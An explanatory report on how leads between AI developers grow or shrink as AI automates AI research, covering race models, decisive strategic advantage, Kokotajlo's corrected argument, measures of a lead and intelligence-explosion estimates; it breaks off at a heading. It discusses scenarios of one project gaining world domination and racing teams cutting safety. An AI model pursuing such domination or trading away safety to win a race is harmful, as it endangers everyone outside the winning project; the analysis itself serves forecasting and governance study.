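# How leads between AI developers grow or shrink as AI progress accelerates

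## Race models, takeoff and the question of the lead

An AI developer has a lead when its systems can do more than those of its rivals. The lead grows or shrinks as the leader and follower each improve and as some of what the leader learns reaches the follower. This section is about how leads change when progress speeds up, above all when AI systems take over the research that produces better AI systems. A head start of a few months means little in an industry that changes slowly, but it could matter a great deal in one where a year's progress takes a few weeks.

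### Who is racing, and with what

Most of the competitors in the AI race are companies. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, examined the most capable internal models of Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI for its first Frontier Risk Report, according to METR's *Progress Report* (2026). Chinese developers such as DeepSeek compete with these four, so the contest between companies is also one between the United States and China. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, discusses the stakes for states in *The Free World Must Prevail*, a chapter of his 2024 essay series *Situational Awareness*. He argues that a country can fall behind in stealth aircraft or hypersonic missiles and make up for it elsewhere, but that whoever leads on superintelligence (AI far beyond human ability) will completely dominate everyone else.

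AI progress has two broad sources, hardware and software. Hardware means the number and quality of chips. In *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) use "software" in a sense that includes algorithms, code, training data and the way a company runs its research. Researchers and engineers need chips to produce software because they test most ideas by running experiments.

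Effective compute combines the two sources in one number, E = A × C. C is a developer's computing power, and A is the efficiency of its software, meaning how much capability it gets from each unit of computing. Suppose, for illustration, that a leader has twice as many chips as the follower and gets three times as much capability from each. Its effective compute is then six times the follower's. A follower has to buy or build its own chips, but it can gain software efficiency through leaks, because software is largely knowledge.

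Forethought's *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* (2025) uses an estimate from the research group Epoch AI that effective compute has grown about tenfold a year. For software alone, Chan and colleagues use a doubling time of about 4.5 months for training efficiency, or roughly sixfold growth a year. The two figures rest on different methods, so dividing one by the other would not give a sound estimate of the growth in chips. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* reports that the best score on a composite index of capability rose almost twice as fast over the latest two years as over the two before. Epoch AI dates the change to April 2024, well before AI did much of the research, and notes that it coincided with the rise of reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering.

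### What it means to automate AI research

Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, published in June 2026, divides the work of building a frontier model into engineering and research. Engineers write the code, set up the infrastructure and oversee training. Researchers decide which experiments to run, interpret the results and choose what to try next. Automation has gone much further in engineering than in research. In the interviews behind *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026), 17 participants expected roughly the same sequence, in which AI first speeds up programming, then handles research sub-tasks under human direction, and finally runs whole research cycles by itself.

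The companies' own figures for 2026 put them somewhere in the middle of that sequence. In Anthropic's figures, collected by Chan and colleagues, AI's share of approved code rose from low single digits in January 2025 to over 80% in May 2026, and the share of research and development work that AI completed with only high-level supervision rose from 1% to 26% between March and August 2026. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), from September, announced an "automated research intern", by which the company means a system that carries out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. Its research staff were by then using 3.1 agent-workdays for every workday of human labour. Yet people had stepped in at least once in over half of the four-to-eight-hour tasks that agents completed successfully, and very little of what the agents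 wrote was high-level planning. Udinmwen (2026) reported in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* that by November OpenAI's agents were finishing 46% of two-to-four-hour research tasks unaided, though they failed three quarters of the complex coding tasks for the systems that serve models.

Heavy use of AI agents does not necessarily mean faster progress, so the capabilities of the resulting models are better evidence. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examines these. According to Mowshowitz's summary in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026), capabilities at Anthropic were advancing at about twice the rate of March 2024 to October 2025, with an uncertainty range of roughly 1.3 to 3 times. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, adds that METR tentatively credits AI assistance with about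 80% of the current acceleration, and that the estimated speed-up falls to 1.4 times when the analysis includes other companies' models. Much of the evidence also comes from tasks with clear right answers. Progress does seem to have sped up, mainly because of AI, but the size of the speed-up is uncertain.

Full automation would be a much larger change, because chips could then do the work of researchers. Chan and colleagues estimate that OpenAI alone could run about 20 million automated researchers, give or take a factor of ten, assuming an expert-level system needs about as much computing power to run as today's systems. OpenAI can generate on the order of 10¹³ tokens (word fragments) a day, and on a set of research tasks, models produced about 500,000 tokens in runs of up to eight hours, roughly one researcher-day. Frontier companies employ thousands of researchers. Twenty million automated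 researchers would achieve less than twenty million times what one does, since they would duplicate each other's work and wait for the same chips to run experiments. But better software would let the same chips run more or better researchers, who would then improve the software again.

### Three feedback loops

The mathematician I. J. Good argued in 1965 that a machine that surpassed people at every intellectual activity would also surpass them at designing machines, which would lead to an "intelligence explosion". In their Forethought essay, Tom Davidson, Rose Hadshar and William MacAskill divide this feedback loop into three. In the software loop, AI improves algorithms, data and training methods. In the chip technology loop, AI does the design and research work of firms such as NVIDIA, TSMC and ASML, so that the same factories make better chips. In the chip production loop, AI and robots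 mine raw materials, build more factories and make more chips.

| Loop | Main delay before gains feed back | Chance that this loop alone accelerates progress | Room for growth in effective compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software | Training a new model: about 3 months | about 50% | about 10¹²-fold |
| Chip technology | Refitting factories and printing new chips: many months | about 65% | about 10⁶-fold |
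| Chip production | Building new factories: years | about 80% | about 10⁵-fold, using energy captured on Earth |

The essay calls these numbers very rough, and they leave out the effects of regulation and war. The ordering is better supported. AI will probably automate software work first, because the work is entirely virtual, AI companies hold the data on how they do it, and it has the shortest delays. Each later loop would then add to the earlier ones. If software alone drives runaway progress on a fixed stock of chips, the result is a software intelligence explosion. If it cannot, software and chip technology together still might (about 75%), or all three loops together (about 90%).

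Each loop also has different owners. A company with chips and good algorithms can run the software loop inside its own data centres, so Davidson and his co-authors expect that loop to concentrate power the most, possibly in one company, and most likely in the United States, where most AI chips are. The chip technology loop involves suppliers in Taiwan, South Korea, Japan and the Netherlands. They have more than one customer, so a better chip need not favour the leader. The production loop needs a broad industrial base and permissive rules, so it could include China and the Gulf states.

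### Takeoff and decisive strategic advantage

Takeoff usually means the transition from AI that roughly matches people to AI that far exceeds them. In a hard takeoff, also called a fast takeoff or "FOOM", this happens too quickly for people to react. A soft takeoff is more gradual but could still be fast by historical standards. The AI researcher Paul Christiano, a prominent proponent of the soft version, has described the future as like the Industrial Revolution but 10 to 100 times faster. Some people, including Naam (2026) in *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?*, doubt that either kind of takeoff is coming.

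In *Superintelligence* (2014), Nick Bostrom argues that the speed of takeoff affects whether the leading project gains a decisive strategic advantage, which he defines as a superiority, in technology and otherwise, large enough to allow complete world domination. A project gains this advantage if it is far enough ahead of the rest. *Superintelligence 7*, Katja Grace's (2014) summary of the chapter, says that leading projects in past technologies have typically been a few months to a few years ahead of the next. In a hypothetical race where the follower is six months behind, a three-week takeoff would be over for the leader before the follower's began. If takeoff lasted five years, both would be in takeoff together for most of that time. Bostrom adds that even with this overlap, if growth accelerates, a project that starts just behind can still be far inferior when the leader reaches superintelligence.

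The size of lead needed for a decisive strategic advantage depends on the opposition. The EA Forum's *Decisive strategic advantage* entry notes that a technology sufficient to dominate the world of the year 1000 might not be sufficient now, and that domination can require far more than the ability to destroy. In a 2016 post, *Decisive Strategic Advantage without a Hard Takeoff (part 1)*, Kaj Sotala argued that a hard takeoff would be enough to produce such an advantage but is not necessary. He wrote that an AI only moderately good at most things could prevail if its offence in one field, such as biological weapons, beat everyone's defence and it could rebuild afterwards. So a lead in average ability can understate or overstate what the leader could do with it.

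### A race with fixed positions

Formal work on AI races began by studying how competition affects safety, rather than how leads change. In *Racing to the Precipice*, Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013) model n teams competing to build the first powerful AI. The model draws each team's capability c once, at random, between 0 and a ceiling μ. Each team then chooses a level of safety s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (total safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is c − s, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI succeeds with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster. A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e stands for enmity.

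The size of the lead affects the leader's choice of safety level when every team can see every other team's capability. Let Δ be the capability gap between the first and second teams, and s the leader's safety level. To win, the second team must cut its own safety to just under s − Δ, which is then its expected payoff. If it lets the leader win, its expected payoff is s(1 − e), where e is how much less it values a safe win by the leader than its own. It therefore has no reason to cut its safety to win if s − Δ ≤ s(1 − e), which simplifies to s ≤ Δ/e. The leader chooses the highest safety level that meets this condition, which is Δ/e, or full safety if Δ exceeds e. Below full safety, doubling the lead doubles the leader's safety level.

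The best-known result is that more information about teams' capabilities can raise the risk of disaster, because a leader that sees a close rival has reason to take risks. With two teams, full enmity (e = 1) and μ = 2, the formulas give a disaster risk of zero when nobody knows any team's capability, 33% when each team knows only its own, and 42% when everyone knows everything. These values are only illustrative, and the ranking of the last two cases can flip when enmity is low.

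In this model Δ is set by chance. No team learns, copies or invests, and a team cannot use its AI to build a better one. Armstrong and colleagues mention in a footnote that a dynamic process could replace the jump straight to equilibrium, but they leave it out for simplicity. If safety depends on Δ, though, it matters a good deal whether Δ is growing or shrinking. Newer models let Δ change over time. In *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026), for instance, a follower catches up with a leader that has halted. The follower's own research closes a fixed amount of the gap each month, and learning from the leader closes a fixed share of what remains.

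### Do leads compound or erode?

The case for compounding starts from the software loop, in which better AI builds better AI, so whoever is ahead improves faster and gets further ahead. Kokotajlo (2019), in *Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage*, argued that something like this could happen even in Christiano's gradual world. In his toy model, many projects make innovations and either publish or hoard each one. Everyone can use the published innovations, so only the hoarded ones give a project an edge. If the leader hoards ten innovations a month and the follower eight, the gap grows by 24 in a year, even if the rest of the world publishes thousands (these numbers are again illustrative, not estimates). The leader can therefore extend its lead without out-inventing the rest of the world. Kokotajlo then adds the feedback from AI to research, which widens the gap further.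 He puts the chance that a single project could gain a decisive strategic advantage in such a world at 30% or more.

His premise of hoarding looks more realistic now than it may have in 2019. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, on the grounds that the information "could accelerate other AI developers."

The argument that leads erode starts from the historical pattern that new technologies usually spread. In a guest contribution to Grace's 2014 post, Christiano argued that a small group with an advantage still does further research more slowly than everyone else combined, unless the advantage is enormous. He estimated that a team with a billion-dollar budget would need roughly a 10,000-fold jump in productivity to outcompete the rest of the world. That figure is dated because the required jump shrinks as budgets grow, and by the same arithmetic a company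 that spends a hundred times as much needs a hundredfold jump. His point about spreading does not depend on the estimate. As Kokotajlo himself recalls, Britain tried to keep its early industrial technology at home, but spies and entrepreneurs carried it abroad.

*Strategic Competition and Convergence in LLM Leaderboards* (2026) offers some current evidence on this side too. It follows 12 developers and finds that they improve most in the categories where they had lagged the frontier. The relationship between lag and improvement is positive for 10 of the 12 and holds after controlling for overall model strength. This evidence is weaker than it sounds because a developer with a low score has more room to rise, and one that improves in its worst categories can still be just as far behind overall.

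Christiano and Kokotajlo disagree less than their conclusions suggest. In the comments under Grace's post, Christiano agreed that very fast changes in capability would lead to a decisive strategic advantage, especially if they took most of the world by surprise, but he thought such changes unlikely. Kokotajlo accepts that leaks, spies and sales narrow a lead, but he argues that they will not speed up 10 to 100 times just because research does, since people and institutions will still work at human speed. The Soviet Union had spies inside the Manhattan Project and still needed four more years to build its bomb. If change came ten times as fast as in the Industrial Revolution, even a three-year delay would cover thirty years' worth of change at the Industrial Revolution's pace.

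## Four ways to measure a lead, and why they disagree

In 2019, Kokotajlo measured the leader's advantage in hoarded ideas but judged its value in years. He later called this a mistake, because a project's lead in ideas can grow while its lead in years shrinks. Other measures of a lead can also move in opposite directions, so they need exact definitions.

### Definitions and an example

Let L(t) be the leader's capability at time t, and F(t) the follower's, on the same scale. The capability gap is L(t) − F(t), and the capability ratio is L(t)/F(t). The time lead is how long ago the leader was at the follower's present level. The catch-up time is how long the follower would need to reach the leader's present level if the leader stopped today.

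Suppose capability means effective compute, measured in some arbitrary unit. The leader and the follower have each doubled their effective compute every year, and the leader has reached 8 while the follower is at 2. Then progress speeds up. Over the next year, the leader's effective compute grows fivefold, to 40, and the follower's grows fourfold, to 8.

| Measure | Definition | At the start | A year later |
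|---|---|---|---|
| Capability gap (Δ) | Δ = L(t) − F(t) | 6 | 32 |
| Capability ratio (R) | R = L(t) / F(t) | 4 | 5 |
| Time lead (τ) | L(t − τ) = F(t) | 2 years | 1 year |
| Catch-up time (T) | F(t + T) = L(t), if the leader stops at t | 2 years | 1.2 or 2.3 years |

The gap and the ratio have both grown, but the time lead has halved, because the leader was at 8 only a year ago. The catch-up time depends on why the follower sped up. If the follower can keep growing fourfold a year on its own, it needs about 1.2 years to grow from 8 to 40. If it sped up only by copying the leader's new models, it goes back to doubling each year once the leader stops, and needs 2.3 years, so the catch-up time can rise even as the time lead falls.

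*Agreements Have a Clock*, the 2026 paper on pausing AI development, separates these measures for this reason. Its main scenario assumes that the follower is 6 months behind but would need 12 months to catch a leader that halted. Catching up takes longer than the lead because the follower learns most of what it knows from the leader and has less left to learn as it gets closer. If both sides pause, the capability gap stays fixed, but the follower's stock of chips keeps growing, so if it broke the agreement after 24 months it would catch up in 5.7 months instead of 12. Meanwhile, the time lead, taken literally, grows from 6 months to 30, because two years have passed since the pause began and neither side has advanced. A government worried about cheating would therefore want to know the catch-up time, because the time lead would badly mislead it.

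Real data can behave like this too. *A New Perspective in Comparative Analysis of Information Society Indicators* (Sicherl, 1999) compared countries by the number of internet hosts (computers connected to the internet) per 10,000 people. At the end of 1996 Finland, the leader, had 8.8 times as many as Slovenia and was 2.9 years ahead. By August 1999 the ratio had fallen to 8.0, but the time lead had grown to 4.8 years. Slovenia's number of hosts per person had almost stopped growing, so each year added most of a year to its lag. Sicherl warns that the data may exaggerate this slowdown, but anyone who followed only the ratio would still have thought Slovenia was catching up.

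### Faster growth shortens a time lead

Sicherl had worked out the relationship between these measures earlier, for inequalities between countries, regions and social groups. In the simplest case the leader grows exponentially at a constant rate g. Its capability τ years ago was then L(t) × e^(−gτ). Setting this equal to the follower's capability today gives

τ = ln R / g

so the time lead is the logarithm of the ratio divided by the leader's growth rate. To get the catch-up time, divide by the follower's growth rate instead, provided that the follower would grow just as fast without the leader. If both sides double their growth rates and the ratio stays the same, both times halve.

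In Sicherl's data (*A New Measure of Disparities in Development*, 1987), men's average real wage in 1976 was 37% higher than women's, and men had reached the women's 1976 level seven years earlier. Real wages grow by a few percent a year, while effective compute grows tenfold a year in the estimate Forethought uses. If that estimate is right, a 37% advantage in effective compute is a time lead of about seven weeks.

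The formula also helps explain how the United States could have far more compute than China but only a short lead. *Why America Wins*, by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group that includes Kokotajlo, describes a scenario in which America has five times China's compute but China is only three to six months behind. The group says this is because national totals matter less than how much compute one project can use. It put Google's share of the world's advanced compute at about 15%, OpenAI's at 5–10% and DeepSeek's at barely 1%, and it expected China to pool more of its chips in a single effort. But even if each country put all its compute into one project, with equally good software, a fivefold advantage would be a lead of only about eight months at tenfold annual growth, or four months at hundredfold growth. These figures are illustrations, since real growth is not so steady.

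The catch-up time is how long a follower needs to reach the leader's present level, which differs from how long it needs to draw level with a leader that keeps growing. Sicherl calculates the second time by dividing the logarithm of the ratio of the leader's level to the follower's by the difference between their growth rates. For example, if a leader is four times ahead and doubles every year, a follower that triples every year would reach the leader's present level in about 1.3 years but would need 3.4 years to draw level. A follower that grows no faster than the leader never draws level, however short its catch-up time.

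### Which measures depend on the scale

The size of a capability gap depends on how it is measured. Suppose the leader's model answers 60% of the questions on a test and the follower's answers 50%, and that their next models answer 95% and 90%. The gap has halved from 10 percentage points to 5. But the follower's first model made 1.25 times as many errors as the leader's, and its next model makes twice as many. Both descriptions are correct, but neither measures how much work separates the two developers.

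The same problem affects the catch-up among developers reported in *Strategic Competition and Convergence in LLM Leaderboards*, where a gap 10 points larger is associated with 4.8 points more improvement. A point near the top of a leaderboard may take much longer to gain than a point near the bottom, so this result doesn't show that a lagging developer makes up about half its delay in time with each release.

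The time lead does not have this problem. If the leader's model scored 90% eight months ago and the follower's scores 90% today, the time lead is eight months whether one counts correct answers or errors. More generally, suppose every capability level x is replaced with h(x), where h is any function that keeps the levels in the same order. If L(t − τ) = F(t), then h(L(t − τ)) = h(F(t)), so τ stays the same. By the same argument, so does the catch-up time. The capability ratio stays the same under a change of units, such as counting in thousands, but under very few other changes. On a logarithmic scale, the gap is the logarithm of the ratio.

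A time lead still depends on which abilities the test covers. In 1997, by Sicherl's figures, Italy was 18.3 years ahead of Slovenia in GDP per person but 1.6 years behind in internet hosts. A developer could likewise be months ahead in coding and behind in biology. The AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* proposes that governments track models with a single measure such as the Epoch Capabilities Index, perhaps with more weight on dangerous abilities such as automating AI research. Changing the weights can change which of two models counts as better, so it can change the time lead or even reverse it.

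### What Kokotajlo argued in 2019

Kokotajlo was replying to people who, like Christiano, doubted that one project could out-invent the rest of the world. They also expected coalitions to form to counterbalance any front-runner.

In his reply, Kokotajlo compared the military strength of countries using the Elo ratings from chess, where a 400-point advantage means roughly a 90% chance of winning. He argued that several times in the last 300 years, the strongest country would have rated at least 400 points above the whole world of 30 years earlier, and he imagined the Germany of 1939 fighting the world of 1910. One commenter doubted this example because the world of 1910 could not have supplied the fuel and steel that the German army needed. But if Kokotajlo is right, a 30-year lead would have been decisive in the industrial era. In Christiano's version of the Industrial Revolution, which runs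 10 or 100 times faster, the equivalent lead is 3 years or 0.3 years.

Leads of that length are fairly common in technology. He thought a project could keep one for the few years that takeoff might last, because its stock of hoarded ideas would grow.

### The correction

In January 2021 Kokotajlo withdrew this last step. In *Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA* (DSA means decisive strategic advantage), Kokotajlo (2021) wrote that he had confused a lead in ideas with a lead in clock time. He still believed that a lead of 0.3 to 3 years would probably be decisive in such a world, and that such leads were common.

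A lead measured in time can shrink while the same lead measured in ideas stays constant. Suppose the leader has 100 ideas that the follower lacks. If each side finds 100 ideas a year, the follower needs a year to find as many, so the leader is a year ahead. If each side finds 1,000 ideas a year, the same 100 ideas are a lead of about five weeks, a tenth as long.

To preserve a time lead, a project's stock of private ideas therefore has to grow as fast as the pace of discovery. To show when this happens, Kokotajlo used a version of his toy model in which each project discovers ideas at a rate proportional to the number it can already use, private and public together.

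If every project keeps all its ideas to itself, the leader's larger stock of ideas lets it discover new ones faster, so its lead in ideas grows while its time lead stays the same. Kokotajlo compares this to two identical cars that accelerate onto a motorway three seconds apart. If both accelerate at 3 metres per second squared, for instance, they are about 22 metres apart when the first has been moving for four seconds and 90 metres apart once both are travelling at 30 metres per second, but the second car is three seconds behind throughout.

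The time lead stays the same here because the follower speeds up later than the leader. In the earlier example, the leader has 100 extra ideas and a one-year lead. If it reaches the point where its research becomes ten times faster, the follower, with no access to the leader's ideas, reaches that point a year later. During that year the leader finds 1,000 ideas and the follower finds 100, so the gap grows from 100 ideas to 1,000. At the new pace, a gap of 1,000 ideas is again a one-year lead.

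Now suppose that 90% of the leader's new ideas come from public discoveries. In Kokotajlo's image, most of the first car's acceleration now comes from a strong wind that blows on both cars equally. Both projects speed up at once, so the follower does not spend a year at the old pace while the leader pulls away. The leader gains 1,000 ideas a year, of which 900 are public and 100 are its own. Even if the follower finds no private ideas at all, the gap after a year is only 200 ideas, which is a time lead of about ten weeks. To get its one-year lead back, the leader needs a gap of 1,000 ideas, and at this rate that takes nine years. If the follower finds 80 private ideas a year, it takes 45. (The steady pace after the speed-up is a simplification; in Kokotajlo's model discovery keeps accelerating, which makes a lead of a given length harder still to rebuild.)

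Kokotajlo concluded that, for a project that contributes only a small part of general progress, keeping a three-year lead through a soft takeoff would be almost as hard as growing a three-year lead into a 30-year lead during the twentieth century. When a commenter said the error did not undermine the main claim, he agreed that a soft takeoff could still lead to a decisive strategic advantage. But he thought his argument now supported something close to the opposite conclusion, because the more widely progress is spread, the more acceleration shrinks the leader's lead in time.

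The correction depends heavily on the 90% figure, which Kokotajlo chose as an illustration, not an estimate. He thought that a single company doing 30% of the strategically relevant research at the start of a takeoff lasting several years would probably have enough for a decisive strategic advantage. Another commenter repeated the point that leaks and spying would not speed up as much as research, so hoarding ideas might become easier. Kokotajlo agreed that this would help the leader but was unsure whether it would outweigh the automatic shrinking of the lead. The toy model cannot settle this because the share of ideas that become public is one of its inputs.

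### Whether power follows ideas or time

Another objection in the comments was that the ability to dominate might depend on the lead in ideas, not the lead in time. An army with 100 inventions that its enemy lacks has the same advantage in battle whether the enemy would need a year or five weeks to copy them, as long as the battle happens before the enemy can do so.

Kokotajlo answered "Maybe" and admitted that his model was makeshift. He had assumed that power comes from the time lead, and then also that the time lead needed for dominance shrinks as progress speeds up. He suspected a better model would be based on the lead in ideas. He said that such a model would be well supported if the number of years needed for dominance had fallen in proportion to the rise in ideas per year.

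His two assumptions together come close to that model. Suppose the world found 100 ideas a year in the industrial era and a 30-year lead, or 3,000 ideas, was decisive. At ten times the pace, the world finds 3,000 ideas in three years, which is the shorter lead he thought would be decisive in a faster world. So if the necessary time lead shrinks by the same factor that progress speeds up, the necessary number of ideas stays the same.

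Measured in private ideas, the lead does not shrink when progress accelerates. A project that is three years ahead at the old pace has 300 private ideas, and it still has them when everyone speeds up tenfold, although its time lead drops to about 16 weeks. But the objection is not enough to support the 2019 argument, because the project needs 3,000 ideas to dominate, and if most new ideas are public, faster progress alone will not increase its stock tenfold.

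Ideas are also an awkward unit for measuring a lead. One commenter pointed out that the easy ideas in a field tend to come first, so later ones take more time and resources to find. The same commenter distinguished a broad lead across many capabilities from a tall one, an overwhelming advantage in a single important capability. Kokotajlo accepted that ideas get harder to find but thought this probably did not contradict his model. It still makes a count of ideas hard to interpret. One hoarded idea might double the efficiency of training while a hundred others save a few percent between them, so the meaning of a 100-idea lead depends on the scale, as it does for a 10-point lead on a leaderboard.

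## What growth laws do to a head start when AI speeds up AI research

Two AI developers that follow the same path without learning from each other stay the same time apart however fast they accelerate, like Kokotajlo's two cars, which stay three seconds apart. Suppose the follower reaches every level of capability six months after the leader. If L(t) and F(t) are the leader's and follower's capabilities in month t, then F(t) = L(t − 6), so the time lead is always six months, whether capability grows linearly, exponentially or faster. The catch-up time, which is how long the follower needs to reach the leader's current level, is also six months. The growth law only affects the size of the capability gap, which is how much the leader gained over the last six months.

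### The ratio under three growth laws

If the leader's capability L grows at a constant rate g, the capability ratio is R = e^(gτ), which is the formula for the time lead rearranged. This also holds when the growth rate varies, if g is the leader's average growth rate over the last τ months, because the growth rate is the slope of ln L, and so ln L has risen by gτ since the leader was where the follower is now. For a given time lead, the ratio therefore rises and falls with the leader's recent growth rate.

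Under linear growth, the leader gains the same amount every month, which is a shrinking percentage of what it already has, so R falls towards 1. Under exponential growth, the percentage is constant, and so is R. Under superexponential growth, R rises, and it rises without limit if the growth rate also rises without limit.

A common example of superexponential growth is the hyperbola L(t) = k/(t* − t), where k is a constant and t* is the date at which the formula gives infinite capability. The curve gets steeper and steeper as it nears t*, where it has what mathematicians call a vertical asymptote. The follower's capability is k/(t* − t + τ), so

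R = 1 + τ/(t* − t)

The table is an illustration, not an estimate. Under each law, the leader starts at 5 and the follower at 4, and the time lead is always six months.

| Months from the start | Months until the leader reaches t* | Linear growth | Exponential growth | Hyperbolic growth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 24 | 5 and 4, ratio 1.25 | 5 and 4, ratio 1.25 | 5 and 4, ratio 1.25 |
| 18 | 6 | 8 and 7, ratio 1.14 | 9.8 and 7.8, ratio 1.25 | 20 and 10, ratio 2 |
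| 23 | 1 | 8.8 and 7.8, ratio 1.13 | 11.8 and 9.4, ratio 1.25 | 120 and 17, ratio 7 |

No real developer reaches infinity, so a hyperbola can describe at most part of a developer's progress. Assuming that the follower takes "the same path" is also a strong assumption, because it means the follower has as many chips at each stage as the leader had and finds the same improvements in the same time.

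### Why r = 1 is the dividing line

Better software lets a fixed stock of chips run more automated researchers, which speeds up progress, but each improvement is also harder to find than the last. In Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), Eth and Davidson use a toy model to show how these two effects work against each other.

Suppose one automated researcher writes one paper a month. After two papers, software efficiency has doubled and the same chips can run two researchers. If the next doubling takes six papers and the one after that takes 18, the first three doublings take 2, 3 and 4.5 months, and progress slows. If each doubling instead takes 1.5 times as many papers as the last, the first three take 2, 1.5 and about 1.1 months, and an infinite number of doublings would take eight months in total. If the number of papers doubles each time,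 every doubling takes two months and growth is exponential.

The returns to software research, r, turn this into a general rule. Let I be all the research done so far. By definition, software efficiency A doubles r times whenever I doubles, so A is proportional to I^r, and A's growth rate is r times I's. With fixed chips and fully automated research, the amount of new research each month is proportional to A, so I grows at a rate proportional to A/I. Since I is proportional to A^(1/r), it follows that

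growth rate of A ∝ A^(1 − 1/r)

If r is above 1, the exponent is positive and the growth rate rises as software improves. The growth rate falls if r is below 1 and stays constant if r is exactly 1.

Each doubling takes 2^(1/r − 1) times as long as the one before. If the first takes a month and r is 0.7, each takes about 35% longer than the last, though software still improves about thirtyfold in the first ten months. If r is 3, each takes 63% as long as the last, so the next three take about 19, 12 and 8 days. So when r is below 1, progress can be very fast for a year, but the ratio between two isolated developers can't keep growing.

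For r above 1, the formula gives a hyperbola raised to the power r/(r − 1). With r = 2, the ratios in the last column of the table are squared. A six-month lead then gives a ratio of about 1.6 when the leader is 24 months from t*, 4 at six months and 49 at one month.

### How large is r?

Researchers can estimate r before AI does the research, by dividing the growth rate of software efficiency by the growth rate of human research effort. Both are hard to measure. Eth and Davidson give most weight to a study of computer vision by Epoch AI, which measured effort by the number of researchers in the field. Its central estimate of r was 1.4, with a range of 0.8 to 2.4. Epoch AI's central estimates for other fields run from 0.8 for computer chess to 3.5 for programs that solve logic problems. For algorithms in general, Eth and Davidson divide a typical improvement of 28% a year by roughly 7% annual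 growth in the number of programmers and computer science graduates, which gives 4. They advise readers to be especially skeptical of this estimate.

These figures measure only how much less computing a fixed task needs. Eth and Davidson think that new capabilities and improvements made after the main training run could each raise r by up to a factor of two. Their best guess for r is 1 to 4. But all the data come from years when researchers had more and more chips for experiments, so Eth and Davidson lower the range to 0.5 to 2 for a fixed stock of chips. That range includes values on both sides of the dividing line.

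In a follow-up paper, *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, Davidson and Houlden (2025) make five adjustments to the computer vision estimate and settle on a median of 1.2.

| Reason for the adjustment | r afterwards |
|---|---|
| Starting point: computer vision | 1.4 |
| More efficient training also makes models more capable | 2.8 |
| Fine-tuning, prompting and tools add further gains | 4 |
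| Computing power for experiments stops growing | 3 |
| Researchers can no longer find easy improvements at each new scale of hardware | 1.7 |
| Returns get worse before full automation, assumed to come around 2030 | 1.2 |

Each step has a reason behind it, but the result depends heavily on the adjustment for fine-tuning, prompting and tools. Without it, the estimate falls to about 0.8, and progress would slow down instead of speeding up. Davidson and Houlden allow for this with a wide range, from 0.4 to 3.6. They give a probability of about 60% that progress will accelerate after full automation, but this is only the share of their chosen range above 1.

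### How much progress, and how fast

Davidson and Houlden's forecast begins when AI can replace every researcher at a company with 30 equally capable systems, each thinking 30 times as fast as a person. From then on the company's computing power stays constant and nobody pauses the work for safety or legal reasons. Their simulation draws four numbers at random, many times over:

- The initial speed-up in software progress is between 2 and 32 times, with a median of 8.
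- The returns to software research, r, are between 0.4 and 3.6.
- Software can improve by a factor of between 10⁶ and 10¹⁶ before it reaches its limits, and r falls steadily to zero on the way there.
- Doubling the number of researchers working in parallel raises the pace of progress by a factor of 2^p, where p is between 0.15 and 0.6, so the pace less than doubles.

In about 60% of the simulations, more than three years of AI progress happen in one year, and in about 20%, more than ten years do. A year of progress here means a year of overall progress at recent rates. Software contributed about half of that progress, so three years of progress requires six years' worth of software improvements.

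The initial speed-up accounts for more of this result than the feedback loop does. If software progress became eight times faster and then stayed at that pace, six years of progress at the old pace would take nine months. In this model, each doubling takes 2^(p(1/r − 1)) times as long as the last. With the median values, r = 1.2 and p = 0.3, each doubling is at first only about 3% shorter than the one before, and progress starts to slow about a sixth of the way to the limits. For the head start, this means the ratio would jump to a new level when the leader automates its research and then change more slowly.

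Davidson and Houlden say that their results depend significantly on guesswork and subjective judgement. Their estimate of the initial speed-up is based partly on a survey of five researchers, whose answers ranged from 2 to 20 times for overall progress. The distance to the limits is the most uncertain number. They estimate it by comparing AI training with human learning, then multiplying guesses about how much an ideal system could improve on human learning, such as a factor of 3 to 300 for higher-quality data. They also note that AI might make the easier discoveries before it can fully automate research, which would leave less room for an explosion afterwards. They checked this by simulating gradual automation, and the main result held. But the check relies on many of the same guesses, so the percentages are best read as a summary of two informed people's uncertainty.

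### How three months become 27

Davidson and Houlden also estimate a chance of about 40% that three years of progress fit into four months. During those four months, the leader would make nine months of ordinary progress every month. The table illustrates this with a follower who is three months behind and goes through the same burst three months later. It assumes that each burst runs at an even pace and that each developer then returns to the ordinary pace. Progress is measured in months at the ordinary pace, starting from the leader's position when its burst begins.

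| Months since the leader's burst began | Leader's progress | Follower's progress | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | −3 | 3 |
| 1 | 9 | −2 | 11 |
| 3 | 27 | 0 | 27 |
| 4 | 36 | 9 | 27 |
| 5 | 37 | 18 | 19 |
| 6 | 38 | 27 | 11 |
| 7 | 39 | 36 | 3 |

The time lead is three months in every row. For one month, that lead is worth 27 months of ordinary progress, and then the gap closes as quickly as it opened. If effective compute ordinarily grows tenfold a year, the ratio of the leader's effective compute to the follower's rises from 1.8 to about 180 and falls back to 1.8. If the leader reached the limits of software and stopped making progress, the gap would fall to zero.

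How long the gap stays at its widest depends on the length of the lead relative to the length of the burst. A leader six months ahead would finish its four-month burst before the follower's began, so the gap would reach 38 months and stay there for two months. With a three-month lead, an eight-month burst at the same pace would keep the gap at 27 months for five months, compared with one month for a four-month burst. In each case, the follower catches up only if the leader does nothing in the meantime to stop it.

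### The time it takes to go round the loop

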